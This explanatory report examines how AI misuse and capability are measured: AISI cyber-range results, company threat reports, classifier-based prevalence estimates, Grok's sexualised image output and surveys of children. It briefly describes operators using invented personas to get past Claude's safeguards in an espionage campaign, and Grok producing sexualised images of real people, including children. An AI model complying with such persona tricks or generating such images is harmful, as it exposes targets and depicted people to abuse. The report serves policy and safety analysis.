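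*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, published in September 2026, treats the model as reaching the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that are not novel. The trial tested models more than a year older, so this doesn't contradict its results. The system card also doesn't show how many novices would succeed with the newer model, since a company can apply a threshold as a precaution without running such a trial. But a government that relied on the trial in late 2026 to judge the risk from current models would be using the wrong evidence.

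### From a small test network to a hardened one

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can break into simulated computer networks. These tests have also produced low scores that newer models beat within months.

The first network, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company. Attacking it takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates an industrial control system. Neither network had active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target.

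Someone could have quoted that caution, or the failure on Cooling Tower, as reassurance. But a newer version of Mythos Preview soon completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones as well. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* presents this as a sign that the progress wasn't limited to one company's models.

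AISI then built harder networks. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that the two OpenAI models had compromised the hardest network, Zero Energy, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers hadn't deliberately left a way in. An unrelated technical fault stopped one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

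| Test network | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
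| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security staff or AI defenders were there to respond. One of Windows' built-in protections was off, and the network lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A configuration error also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. However, AISI expects that better software around the models, a larger budget or a human guide could improve their results.

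GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The headline of Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives a much shorter time, perhaps that of the fastest run.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures call for the same caution as the biology trial. If it had 12 attempts, like the other two models, it could have failed them all by bad luck even with a true success rate of about 20%. But the gap between it and its successors is far too large for luck to explain. Another evaluator, Irregular, also found a large gap. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, success on the easiest set of challenges rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, though neither model solved any in the hardest set.

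### Capability and observed misuse

The biology trial and AISI's tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do or help someone do under stated conditions. Nobody involved was trying to cause harm. Observed misuse also depends on whether people want to cause harm, whether they can get a suitable model and reach a target, and whether anyone notices.

Suppose 1,000 people want to use AI to break into a company, 100 of them can get a model without effective safeguards, and each of those 100 tries once. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, there will be one break-in. If a new model succeeds 50% of the time, there will be 50, although nobody's motives have changed. If better safeguards then reduce the number with access to ten, there will be five. A capability test measures only the success rate, while a record of break-ins reflects all these factors but omits cases that nobody detects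 or connects with AI.

So a successful test isn't evidence that criminals are already using the model in this way. The withdrawn ransomware paper made a similar mistake when it inferred AI use in individual attacks from what the gangs supposedly had available. A low count of misuse is equally poor evidence that a model is incapable, because people may not have tried yet.

Capability results usually go out of date faster. AISI's caveat about well-defended networks held for less than eight months, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure was already a poor guide to OpenAI's newest models on the day AISI announced it. Misuse can take longer to catch up with capability. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Fortune that AI video had been available for a couple of years, but campaigns had been slow to adopt it because they worried about ethics and their supporters' reactions. The low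 level of AI advertising in 2024 therefore reflected caution as well as the limits of the technology. Once campaigns became less cautious, spending rose from almost nothing to $187 million within one election cycle.

A low misuse count can therefore stay accurate for longer than a low capability result and then become wrong with little warning. That gives defenders good reason to act on capability tests before anyone has counted many attacks. After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, even though the attacks had taken place only in a simulation.

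For the same reason, anyone who quotes a capability result should name the model. The statement "GPT-5.6 Sol failed to compromise Zero Energy under AISI's conditions" will still be true in ten years, but the broader claim that AI can't break into a hardened network would already have been wrong by December 2026.

However, a test result may need to give more than the model's name. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. Constantin (2026) reports in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap additional software then closed the gap between the models. Test results should therefore also specify the tools the model had. They should include the version or date as well, because one Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower and another with the same name completed it.

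## How AI companies measure misuse of their own systems

AI companies have better records of misuse than anyone else, because conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini pass through systems that the companies monitor. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft publish threat reports on some of the misuse they have discovered and stopped. These reports describe individual cases in detail, but none of the four companies appears to publish the share of all use that is abusive, which policymakers would need to judge how common misuse is.

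### From a flagged conversation to a published case

The process usually starts with a classifier, a program that scores conversations for signs of a particular kind of misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists other sources of leads, including the company's enforcement staff, outside partners and public information. Investigators then review what the user did and, where the evidence allows, identify them. Anthropic bans the accounts involved, uses what it learns to improve its defences, and describes some cases publicly.

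Each of these stages affects the numbers. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with a chatbot in a month, the classifier flags 120,000 of them, and one flag in six is correct. If staff have time to review 6,000 randomly chosen flags, they will find about 1,000 abusive conversations. If the company doubles its staff, they will find about 2,000, and the number of bans will roughly double even though users' behavior hasn't changed. If the company publishes its ten most interesting cases each month, the number of published cases will stay the same.

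Anthropic has also analysed a larger group of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya highlighted the finding that 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to write malware. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, and its safeguards may detect someone writing malware more readily than someone researching a target. If they were twice as likely to catch malware writers as other abusers, the share among all abusive accounts would be about 51%.

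The number of banned accounts can also be higher than the number of attackers. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them to get around usage limits, so one group may be behind dozens of bans. Counting prompts would be even more misleading, since the same report describes one hacking group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts about known software flaws.

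### What the four companies publish

| Company | Recent threat reports | What the latest one covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | February, June, August and October 2026 | Two influence operations |
| Anthropic | March, August and November 2025, September 2026 | Selected cases in seven areas, including hacking, fraud and biology |
| Google | February, May, September and November 2026 | Misuse of Gemini and of other companies' AI tools |
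| Microsoft | Yearly, most recently for July 2025 to June 2026 | Trends, cases and figures from its security products |

OpenAI's reports have become narrower. Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, quotes one from June 2025 that covered ten cases, four of them probably of Chinese origin. In 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covered two groups of accounts in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* covered one campaign in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered two in October. The steep fall in cases per report probably reflects the shorter format, not a decline in misuse. Nor do the four cases out of ten in the June 2025 report show that 40% of ChatGPT's misuse comes from China, since OpenAI decided which cases to investigate and publish.

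Google Threat Intelligence Group publishes a report roughly every three months. The latest came out on 16 November 2026, after editions in February, May and September. The May edition drew on Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, Google's team for responding to break-ins. Combining these sources helps identify new methods, but they share no common denominator from which to calculate an overall rate of misuse.

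Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that its cases "aren't typical misuse", but the most notable and novel ones the company has found. In the section on hacking, Anthropic reports finding no malicious activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Mythos. (Elsewhere the report mentions one case of illicit distillation, training another model on their outputs.) The hacking finding is reassuring but could quickly go out of date. It covers only the period up to August 2026 and depends on how well Anthropic can detect misuse, so it doesn't show that hackers never use these models.

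Microsoft has the data to calculate many kinds of rates. It screens an average of 5.2 billion emails a day and compares each reporting year with the one before (Microsoft, 2026). A staff member's summary, published by Microsoft (2026), lists four techniques that made up about 90% of observed attack activity against AI systems on the company's cloud service, led by malicious links at 52%. These percentages describe attacks *on* AI systems, not the share of AI use that is abusive. The summary gives no number for attacks that AI helps to run, only the judgement that volumes "remain low", which can't be used next year to calculate growth.

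An earlier Microsoft figure was a count with no total to compare it against. California Insider's *Microsoft* reports that the company identified more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from hostile governments in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024. Governments were very likely using AI more, but some of the increase could have come from Microsoft examining more material.

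Case reports are still useful, and for rare and serious misuse a detailed description may well be more useful than a percentage. For example, Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. A defence ministry can prepare for this tactic without knowing how common it is.

### The espionage case and its 80 to 90%

Readers can also mistake a percentage from a single case for a general statistic. Anthropic's November 2025 report, *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, describes how a group probably linked to China used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to break into computer networks. MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues hacking methods, records about 30 targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government. The operators split the attacks into small tasks and used invented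 personas to get around Claude's safeguards.

Anthropic says Claude Code carried out 80 to 90% of the intrusion work in one campaign on its own, heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports. Somebody could easily shorten this to "AI carries out 80 to 90% of cyberattacks", which is a claim about all attacks. If hackers had run 1,000 campaigns of equal size that month, and AI had done 85% of the work in this one and none in the others, it would have done 0.085% of all the work. Confusion was particularly likely because MIT had withdrawn its claim about 80% of ransomware attacks only days before.

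Even within the campaign, the percentage depends on what counts as work. Anthropic wrote that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each operation. If an AI agent runs 900 commands while people run 100 and choose every target, the AI's share of the work is 90% when measured by commands and zero when measured by choice of targets.

Several experts doubted Anthropic's account. The researcher Daniel Card called it "a marketing stunt". CyberScoop reported that Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT paper, thought the account lacked transparency and described things that existing tools could do. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025) also noted complaints that AI's role was unclear. The complaint about transparency was fair, because outsiders couldn't check the percentage without Anthropic's records.

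But the broader claim that AI can run much of an attack has held up well. By August 2026, Anthropic had found every type of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals, using AI this way, and British government tests had shown that newer models could do far more. Neither source gives the share of real attacks that work this way.

### Estimating how common misuse is

To estimate prevalence, a company can draw a random sample of all conversations in a week and have trained reviewers judge each one. The share that breaks the rules is an estimate for the whole week. Because misuse is rare, even a large sample may contain few cases. If 0.025% of conversations are abusive, a sample of 10,000 will contain 2.5 abusive conversations on average, and about one sample in twelve will contain none.

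The company therefore needs to run its classifier on a much larger sample and correct for the classifier's mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of abusive conversations that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flags come from both groups:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

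true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The correction for deepfakes in the Canadian election used the same formula. Suppose a classifier flags 0.12% of conversations and has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The true rate is

(0.0012 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.0002 / 0.799 ≈ 0.00025

or about 0.025%, roughly a fifth of the flagged rate. In a million conversations, about 250 would be abusive. The classifier would catch 200 of them, but it would also flag about 1,000 harmless conversations, so five out of six flags would be false.

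The result depends heavily on specificity:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate when the classifier flags 0.12% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.95% | 0.088% |
| 80% | 99.90% | 0.025% |
| 80% | 99.89% | 0.013% |
| 60% | 99.90% | 0.033% |
| 95% | 99.90% | 0.021% |

Lowering specificity by a hundredth of a percentage point halves the estimate. If specificity is below 99.88%, the formula gives an impossible negative rate, which would suggest that the error rates are wrong for the sampled conversations or that the sample is too small.

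Measuring specificity this precisely would require reviewers to check almost 400,000 harmless conversations. Checking only the flagged conversations takes much less work. If the classifier flags 1,200 of a million conversations and reviewers confirm 200, the company knows that at least 0.02% were abusive, whatever the specificity. Missed cases are harder to count. If reviewers check 10,000 random unflagged conversations and find no misuse, up to about 0.03% of unflagged conversations could still plausibly be abusive. That would be about 300 missed cases in the million, more than the 200 the classifier caught. Reviewers can estimate missed cases more precisely by checking more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold for a flag, as long as the calculation corrects for the uneven sampling.

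A company also has to decide whether to count conversations, messages or users. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. This shows that an AI company can state the denominator when it publishes a rate.

### When the classifier or the abusers change

A classifier's error rates also go out of date. Suppose abusers learn to rephrase their requests and sensitivity drops from 80% to 50%, while the true rate of misuse stays at 0.025%. The flagged rate falls slightly, from 0.12% to 0.112%. But if the company still uses the old sensitivity, it will estimate a true rate of 0.016% and report that misuse has fallen by more than a third.

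Harmless use changes too. If a new model attracts many professional security testers, more legitimate conversations will look like hacking, and specificity may fall. A company should therefore remeasure both error rates whenever it releases an important new model, and at regular intervals in between, using recent conversations that people have checked.

Companies also replace or improve their classifiers. Anthropic updated its own after analysing the 832 banned accounts, so they may catch more of the same behaviour in future. If an old classifier flagged 0.12% of conversations in January and a new one flags 0.18% in July, the rate appears to have risen by 50%. But if the new classifier flags 0.17% of the January sample, the increase measured with the same classifier is only about 6%. The company can then correct the 0.17% and 0.18% figures for the new classifier's error rates, after checking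 those rates separately for each month.

Rescoring old conversations with a new classifier requires the company to keep them, which may conflict with its promises to delete them. The company can instead run the old and new classifiers on the same new sample for a month before switching. This shows how much of the change in measured misuse comes from the classifier, at least for that month's conversations.

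### Analysing conversations without reading them all

Random sampling also means that reviewers read what people told a chatbot in private. In December 2024, Anthropic presented a partial solution in *Clio*, a paper by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues. Clio uses an AI model to summarise each conversation without private details, then groups similar summaries. A model writes a description of each group, and the system removes groups with too few users. Analysts can then see, without reading the conversations, that many people are asking for a certain kind of help.

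The researchers tested Clio on almost 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts that were producing spam to manipulate search results. The individual requests looked harmless, but their similarity across accounts revealed the network. Comparing Clio's groups with the output of existing classifiers also showed where the classifiers were wrong, such as when they flagged job seekers who had uploaded their own CVs.

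Clio is better at discovering kinds of misuse than at measuring rare ones. It removes small groups to protect privacy, which can hide an abuse that only 20 people are attempting. The model that writes the summaries can also summarize a conversation incorrectly, so estimates based on the summaries need to be corrected for errors.

Anthropic has since used Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people use Claude for. OpenAI researchers used automated classifiers in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) so that nobody had to read users' messages. Google researchers developed a related system, Urania, which adds random noise to mathematically limit how much the results can reveal about any one conversation. Companies already use such tools to publish what share of use each ordinary kind makes up, and could do the same for common kinds of misuse.

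Social media companies set a precedent by estimating how often users see content that breaks their rules. Facebook samples views of posts and has reviewers label what people saw. Its first estimate for hate speech, for the third quarter of 2020, was 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views. YouTube announced in 2021 that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the last quarter of 2020 were of videos that broke its rules, down by more than 70% from the same quarter of 2017. It warned that the rate could rise temporarily when it changed its rules, because more videos would then count as violations.

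These rates showed whether people were seeing harmful material less often, which totals of deleted posts could not show. But counting conversations on a chatbot measures harm less well than counting views on YouTube, because one abusive conversation may produce nothing usable while another produces a script that fraudsters send to thousands of people. An AI company would need to publish separate rates for fraud, hacking and other categories, and keep describing the most serious cases individually.

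### What the companies can't see

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the company's own services and miss people who run open-weight models on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed one. Microsoft puts the lag at about seven months for orchestrating attacks. A banned abuser may therefore soon have an equally capable tool that nobody monitors. If a fifth of a company's abusers switched to open-weight models, its misuse rate would fall by about a fifth, but the total harm might not fall.

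OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat activity is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several AI models. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts that seemed intended for other models. Each company might see only a harmless-looking part of such an operation. If two companies noticed it, adding their counts would count it twice.

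AI may also play only a small part in an influence operation. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre in Latin America that the Russian operators created. Much of what it published seemed to be original work by local employees who apparently did not know who they were working for. A count of "AI-enabled influence operations" would include the centre alongside campaigns that AI ran almost entirely.

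Stolen access makes the records even less reliable. In one case that Anthropic investigated, hackers stole an API key, a code that lets software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Their activity would have appeared to come from a legitimate customer until somebody noticed.

Investigations of actual attacks can fill some of these gaps. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had very probably used AI to find and exploit a previously unknown software flaw, although it didn't believe they had used Gemini. The evidence was textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score in the code. Investigators who rely on such clues will miss attackers who tidy up the code, and the clues may become rarer as models improve.

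The companies also control what they publish and when. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it planned to keep releasing reports regularly. Its next broad report came ten months later, though it published the analysis of banned accounts in the meantime. A company can gain publicity from catching spies, but it has less reason to publish a misuse rate, because the first to do so could look worse than competitors that publish nothing.

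### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have made some incident reports compulsory:

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to health or property, and disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days | No regular statistics required |
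| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the largest models | "Critical safety incidents", such as harm from a catastrophic risk, or loss of control that causes injury or death | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | Anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The largest developers | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours | Yearly reports from a new state office |

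The EU law also has a separate reporting rule for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

These laws won't produce comparable statistics on misuse, because they define incidents differently and cover accidents as well as deliberate abuse. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most fraud and sexual deepfakes fall far below that threshold, and even the espionage campaign might not have met it. With thresholds this high, a state could receive one report in one year and three in the next purely by chance.

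The laws also don't require companies to report how much people use their models, so nobody could calculate a rate from the number of incidents. Requiring companies to report more common kinds of abuse wouldn't be enough either, as Amazon's reports to NCMEC showed.

A regulator that wanted comparable figures could instead require each large company to estimate the prevalence of a few common kinds of misuse every quarter. The companies would have to use the same definitions and publish the sample size, the flagged rate, and the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, but they wouldn't need to disclose anyone's conversations.

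## How outside researchers measure misuse repeatedly

Outside researchers can sample what a chatbot posts in public, though not people's private conversations with it. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and anyone can see the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it in huge numbers to undress women and children or put them in bikinis. The best-known estimate is that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. This is one of the better early misuse statistics because the researchers knew exactly which pictures they were sampling, but the rate was out of date before they published it.

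### Three million images in eleven days

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok generated on X between 29 December and 8 January, and sorted them with the help of an AI tool. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to 3,002,712. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the *New York Times* story *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that 101 of the sampled images were sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

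For a share p in a random sample of n images, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error for all sexualised images is 0.7 percentage points, so the total was probably between 2.97 and 3.03 million. The share for images of children is only 0.5%, with a margin of 0.1 percentage points. That is a fifth of the share, so the total for these images could be between about 19,000 and 28,000.

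Each sampled image represents 231 images on X, so misjudging a few people's ages would change the estimate for children by more than a thousand images. If the tool mistook an adult for a child in one of every 1,000 sexualised images of adults, about 13 of the 101 would be false positives. The estimate could also be too low, because CCDH counted only people who were "clearly under the age of 18", which probably left out many older teenagers.

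### What counts as sexualised

The definition of a sexualised image matters far more than the sampling error. CCDH counted photorealistic images of people in sexual positions or situations, images showing sexual fluids, and images of anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, so an ordinary picture of an adult on a beach would count. CCDH didn't examine the prompts or the original photographs. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH acknowledged it couldn't tell whether Grok had edited a real picture, whether that picture was already sexualised, or whether the person had consented. If a third of the images were harmless or consensual, the number of abusive ones would be a million lower, a difference of more than 30 times the margin of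 error.

Several other people counted Grok's images at about the same time. Conger and colleagues ran two AI models on 525,000 images, one to find women and the other to classify each image as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. Bouchaud (2026) used Google's Gemini to describe 20,000 images for *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed 24 hours of Grok's posts and classed 85% of the images as sexualised, according to TechSpot.

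| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 85% |

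The 65% and 41% figures differ largely because the researchers counted different groups of people. For women alone, the two teams' estimates roughly agree, even though their methods differed. CCDH estimated almost two million images, and Conger and colleagues estimated at least 1.8 million by applying their 41% to the 4.4 million images that Grok posted in nine days.

Bouchaud's and CCDH's estimates differed more for images of children. Bouchaud manually checked the images that Gemini had classified as showing someone aged 18 or younger, and found 30 of girls or young women in minimal attire, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH's share was more than three times as high, too large a difference to be due to chance. CCDH also counted boys and sexual poses, and its sample covered more of the busiest days. Applied to all 4.6 million images, Bouchaud's share would give about 7,000 images of children,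 compared with CCDH's 23,000.

People then changed the figures as they repeated them. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported Oh's count as about 6,700 images an hour, while Indicator gave 6,700 as the total for 24 hours. The hourly version is almost certainly right, since CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 an hour. The headline of Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) called CCDH's "sexualized" images "sexually explicit". The OECD's incident monitor described them as three million "non-consensual" images in *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), although CCDH had no information about consent.

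X and xAI didn't respond when the *Times* asked for comment. X had earlier blamed users for prompting Grok to make illegal material and threatened to suspend their accounts, according to Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026). In mid-January it announced new restrictions and declared "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement doesn't contradict CCDH's estimate, which includes children in swimwear. Only X had the prompts and original photographs needed to determine how many of the images were non-consensual edits.

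### Why the rate expired, and the EU ban

CCDH's figures work out at 190 sexualised images a minute, a rate that depended on how Grok worked that fortnight. If it had continued for a year, Grok would have posted about 100 million. Grok had posted only 311,762 images of any kind in the nine days before 31 December, when Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini. Its output had changed again by the time CCDH published its estimate on 22 January. Around 9 January, X limited image generation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) found that fewer than 10% of the images showed people in minimal attire on 13 and 14 January, down from about half at the turn of the year.

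The fall on X doesn't show that people stopped using Grok to make sexual images, because the restrictions didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make them in private. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. The count on X also left out the most serious material. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes topless pictures of girls on a dark web forum, whose users said they had made them with Grok.

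In May 2026 the EU agreed to ban nudify apps, an issue the Grok scandal had made more urgent. The official response began before the three-million estimate was published. French authorities opened an investigation on 2 January, the European Commission ordered X to preserve its records about Grok on 8 January, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January. The estimates later reached lawmakers. The *Times* story became part of the record of a US House Judiciary Committee hearing on 4 February, and AI Forensics sent its figures to EU institutions in a policy brief.

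In that brief, AI Forensics reported what it had measured in Grok's posts a few weeks earlier, but also wrote that deepfakes had increased "550% since 2019", a figure that stops in 2023. It asked the Commission to investigate X and to place stronger duties on AI developers. The Grok evidence supports those requests better than it supports a ban on apps, because Grok is a general chatbot built into a social network, and a count of its posts can't show how many people use dedicated nudify apps. A more relevant figure came out only after the ban. ISD found that YouTube and X had sent more than 5.7 million users to such apps between December 2025 and March 2026, according to OECD's *YouTube and X Drive Millions to AI Nudify Apps, Enabling Deepfake Abuse* (2026). The case for the ban didn't depend on either number, since an app whose purpose is to undress people without their consent does harm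 at any scale.

### Incident databases

Incident databases can run for years without a platform's cooperation, because news stories are public. TechRound reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 346 incidents in 2025, of which 179 involved fake audio, video or images. Such databases are good at revealing new kinds of harm but bad at measuring growth, because their entries vary so much in size. The deepfake nudes of girls at Westfield High School in New Jersey are one incident with 57 news reports in the AI Incident Database's *Synthetic media generation technology*. The three million Grok images are one entry in the OECD's monitor, and so are the deepfakes of many journalists around the world in OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfakes Target Journalists, Especially Women, Worldwide* (2026). Onfido's fraud report has its own entry, and so does the claim that deepfakes had grown by nearly 900%,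 in OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025).

The Italian company identifAI, which sells software for detecting AI-generated media, has compiled a much larger collection. Williams (2026), in *Deepfake report finds US & X lead global incidents*, describes more than 10,000 incidents between January 2020 and March 2026, with 46.9% in the United States and 8.2% in the UK, the next highest country. But identifAI included an incident only if English-language media had reported it or someone had explicitly mentioned synthetic media on a social network, so an American case is far more likely to be counted than a Brazilian or Korean one. South Korea's share is 2.1%, though South Koreans made up a quarter of the people depicted on the deepfake pornography sites that Deeptrace examined in 2019.

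If identifAI was k times as likely to find an American incident as one elsewhere, the true American share is

46.9 / (46.9 + 53.1k)

This gives 31% if k is 2 and 15% if k is 5. The company says it used percentages to reduce distortions from raw counts, but a percentage calculated from biased counts is still biased. X's 51.2% share of the spread has the same problem, because researchers can search posts on X but not private messages on WhatsApp.

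Recent events also dominate the collection. IdentifAI found four incidents in January 2020 and 3,165 in March 2026, according to Digiday's *The rise of deepfakes poses a new trust challenge for publishers*. Almost a third of the incidents come from the last month of the 75 covered, so a few big news stories that month could have changed the country shares considerably. The AI Incident Database recorded about 15 deepfake incidents a month in 2025. Misuse can't plausibly have grown enough to explain that gap, so the two sources must define an incident very differently.

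A database could still measure trends if its staff searched the same outlets in the same way each month, dated each case by when it happened and recorded how many people it harmed. Even then, the number of recorded cases could rise because journalists had become more interested in AI misuse.

### Asking children directly

Surveys can reach victims who never appear in the news. In *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026), UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, estimated that at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Interviewers visited households in each country and surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17. UNICEF's researchers then multiplied the percentage who reported this abuse by the number of children online in that country.

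*Through Children's Eyes*, published in September 2026 by UNICEF Innocenti, the agency's research office, gives results for the nine countries then available. The children reported how often certain things had happened to them in the past year, including "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me". Any answer other than "never" counted as a yes. The third column below is approximate because the percentages are weighted.

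| Country | Share of children who said yes | Yes answers per 1,000 children | Estimated number of children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 30 | 502,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 12 | 280,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 14 | 180,000 |
| Colombia | 2.2% | 22 | 96,000 |
| Dominican Republic, North Macedonia, Serbia, Armenia and Montenegro | 0.4% to 4.3% | 100 in total | 56,000 |
| All nine | 2% on average | about 180 | 1.11 million |

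The total of 1.11 million rests on the answers of about 180 children, and about 30 of them, in Brazil, account for almost half of it. If each country had used a simple random sample of 1,000, the total would have a 95% margin of error of about 260,000, giving a range of 850,000 to 1.37 million. The real margin is probably wider, because household surveys usually interview several people in each neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to resemble each other.

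UNICEF's "at least" refers to a different uncertainty, which is that the survey misses the many children who will never find out that somebody has made such an image of them. But some yes answers may be wrong. For example, one young woman from Montenegro told interviewers that somebody had put her head on another person's body, which people could do with ordinary software long before AI. If 0.5% of children said yes by mistake, they would account for about 300,000 of the 1.11 million.

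The figures are also older than they look. The interviews ended in early 2025, according to UNICEF Innocenti's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026), so "the past year" was mostly 2024. UNICEF published the 1.2 million figure in February 2026, during the Grok scandal, and many readers must have assumed it covered the months of the scandal.

UNICEF wrote that the share was one in 25 "in some countries". *Deepfake Abuse Is Abuse* (Global Issues, 2026) dropped that qualifier and wrote one in every 25 children. Among the nine countries in the September report, only the Dominican Republic and North Macedonia reach that level. Across all nine, the estimate is about one child in 53, so the rewording more than doubles the estimated number of victims.

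Repeating the survey would reveal only large changes in this abuse. If the number of Brazilian children who said yes fell from 30 to 15, the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance. A drop to 24 would not be distinguishable at all. To find out within a year whether a new law has reduced the abuse by a fifth, a government would need a sample many times larger.

### Estimating the total from overlapping lists

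Researchers can sometimes compare two incomplete lists of cases to estimate how many are missing from both. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back and see how many of the next catch have marks.

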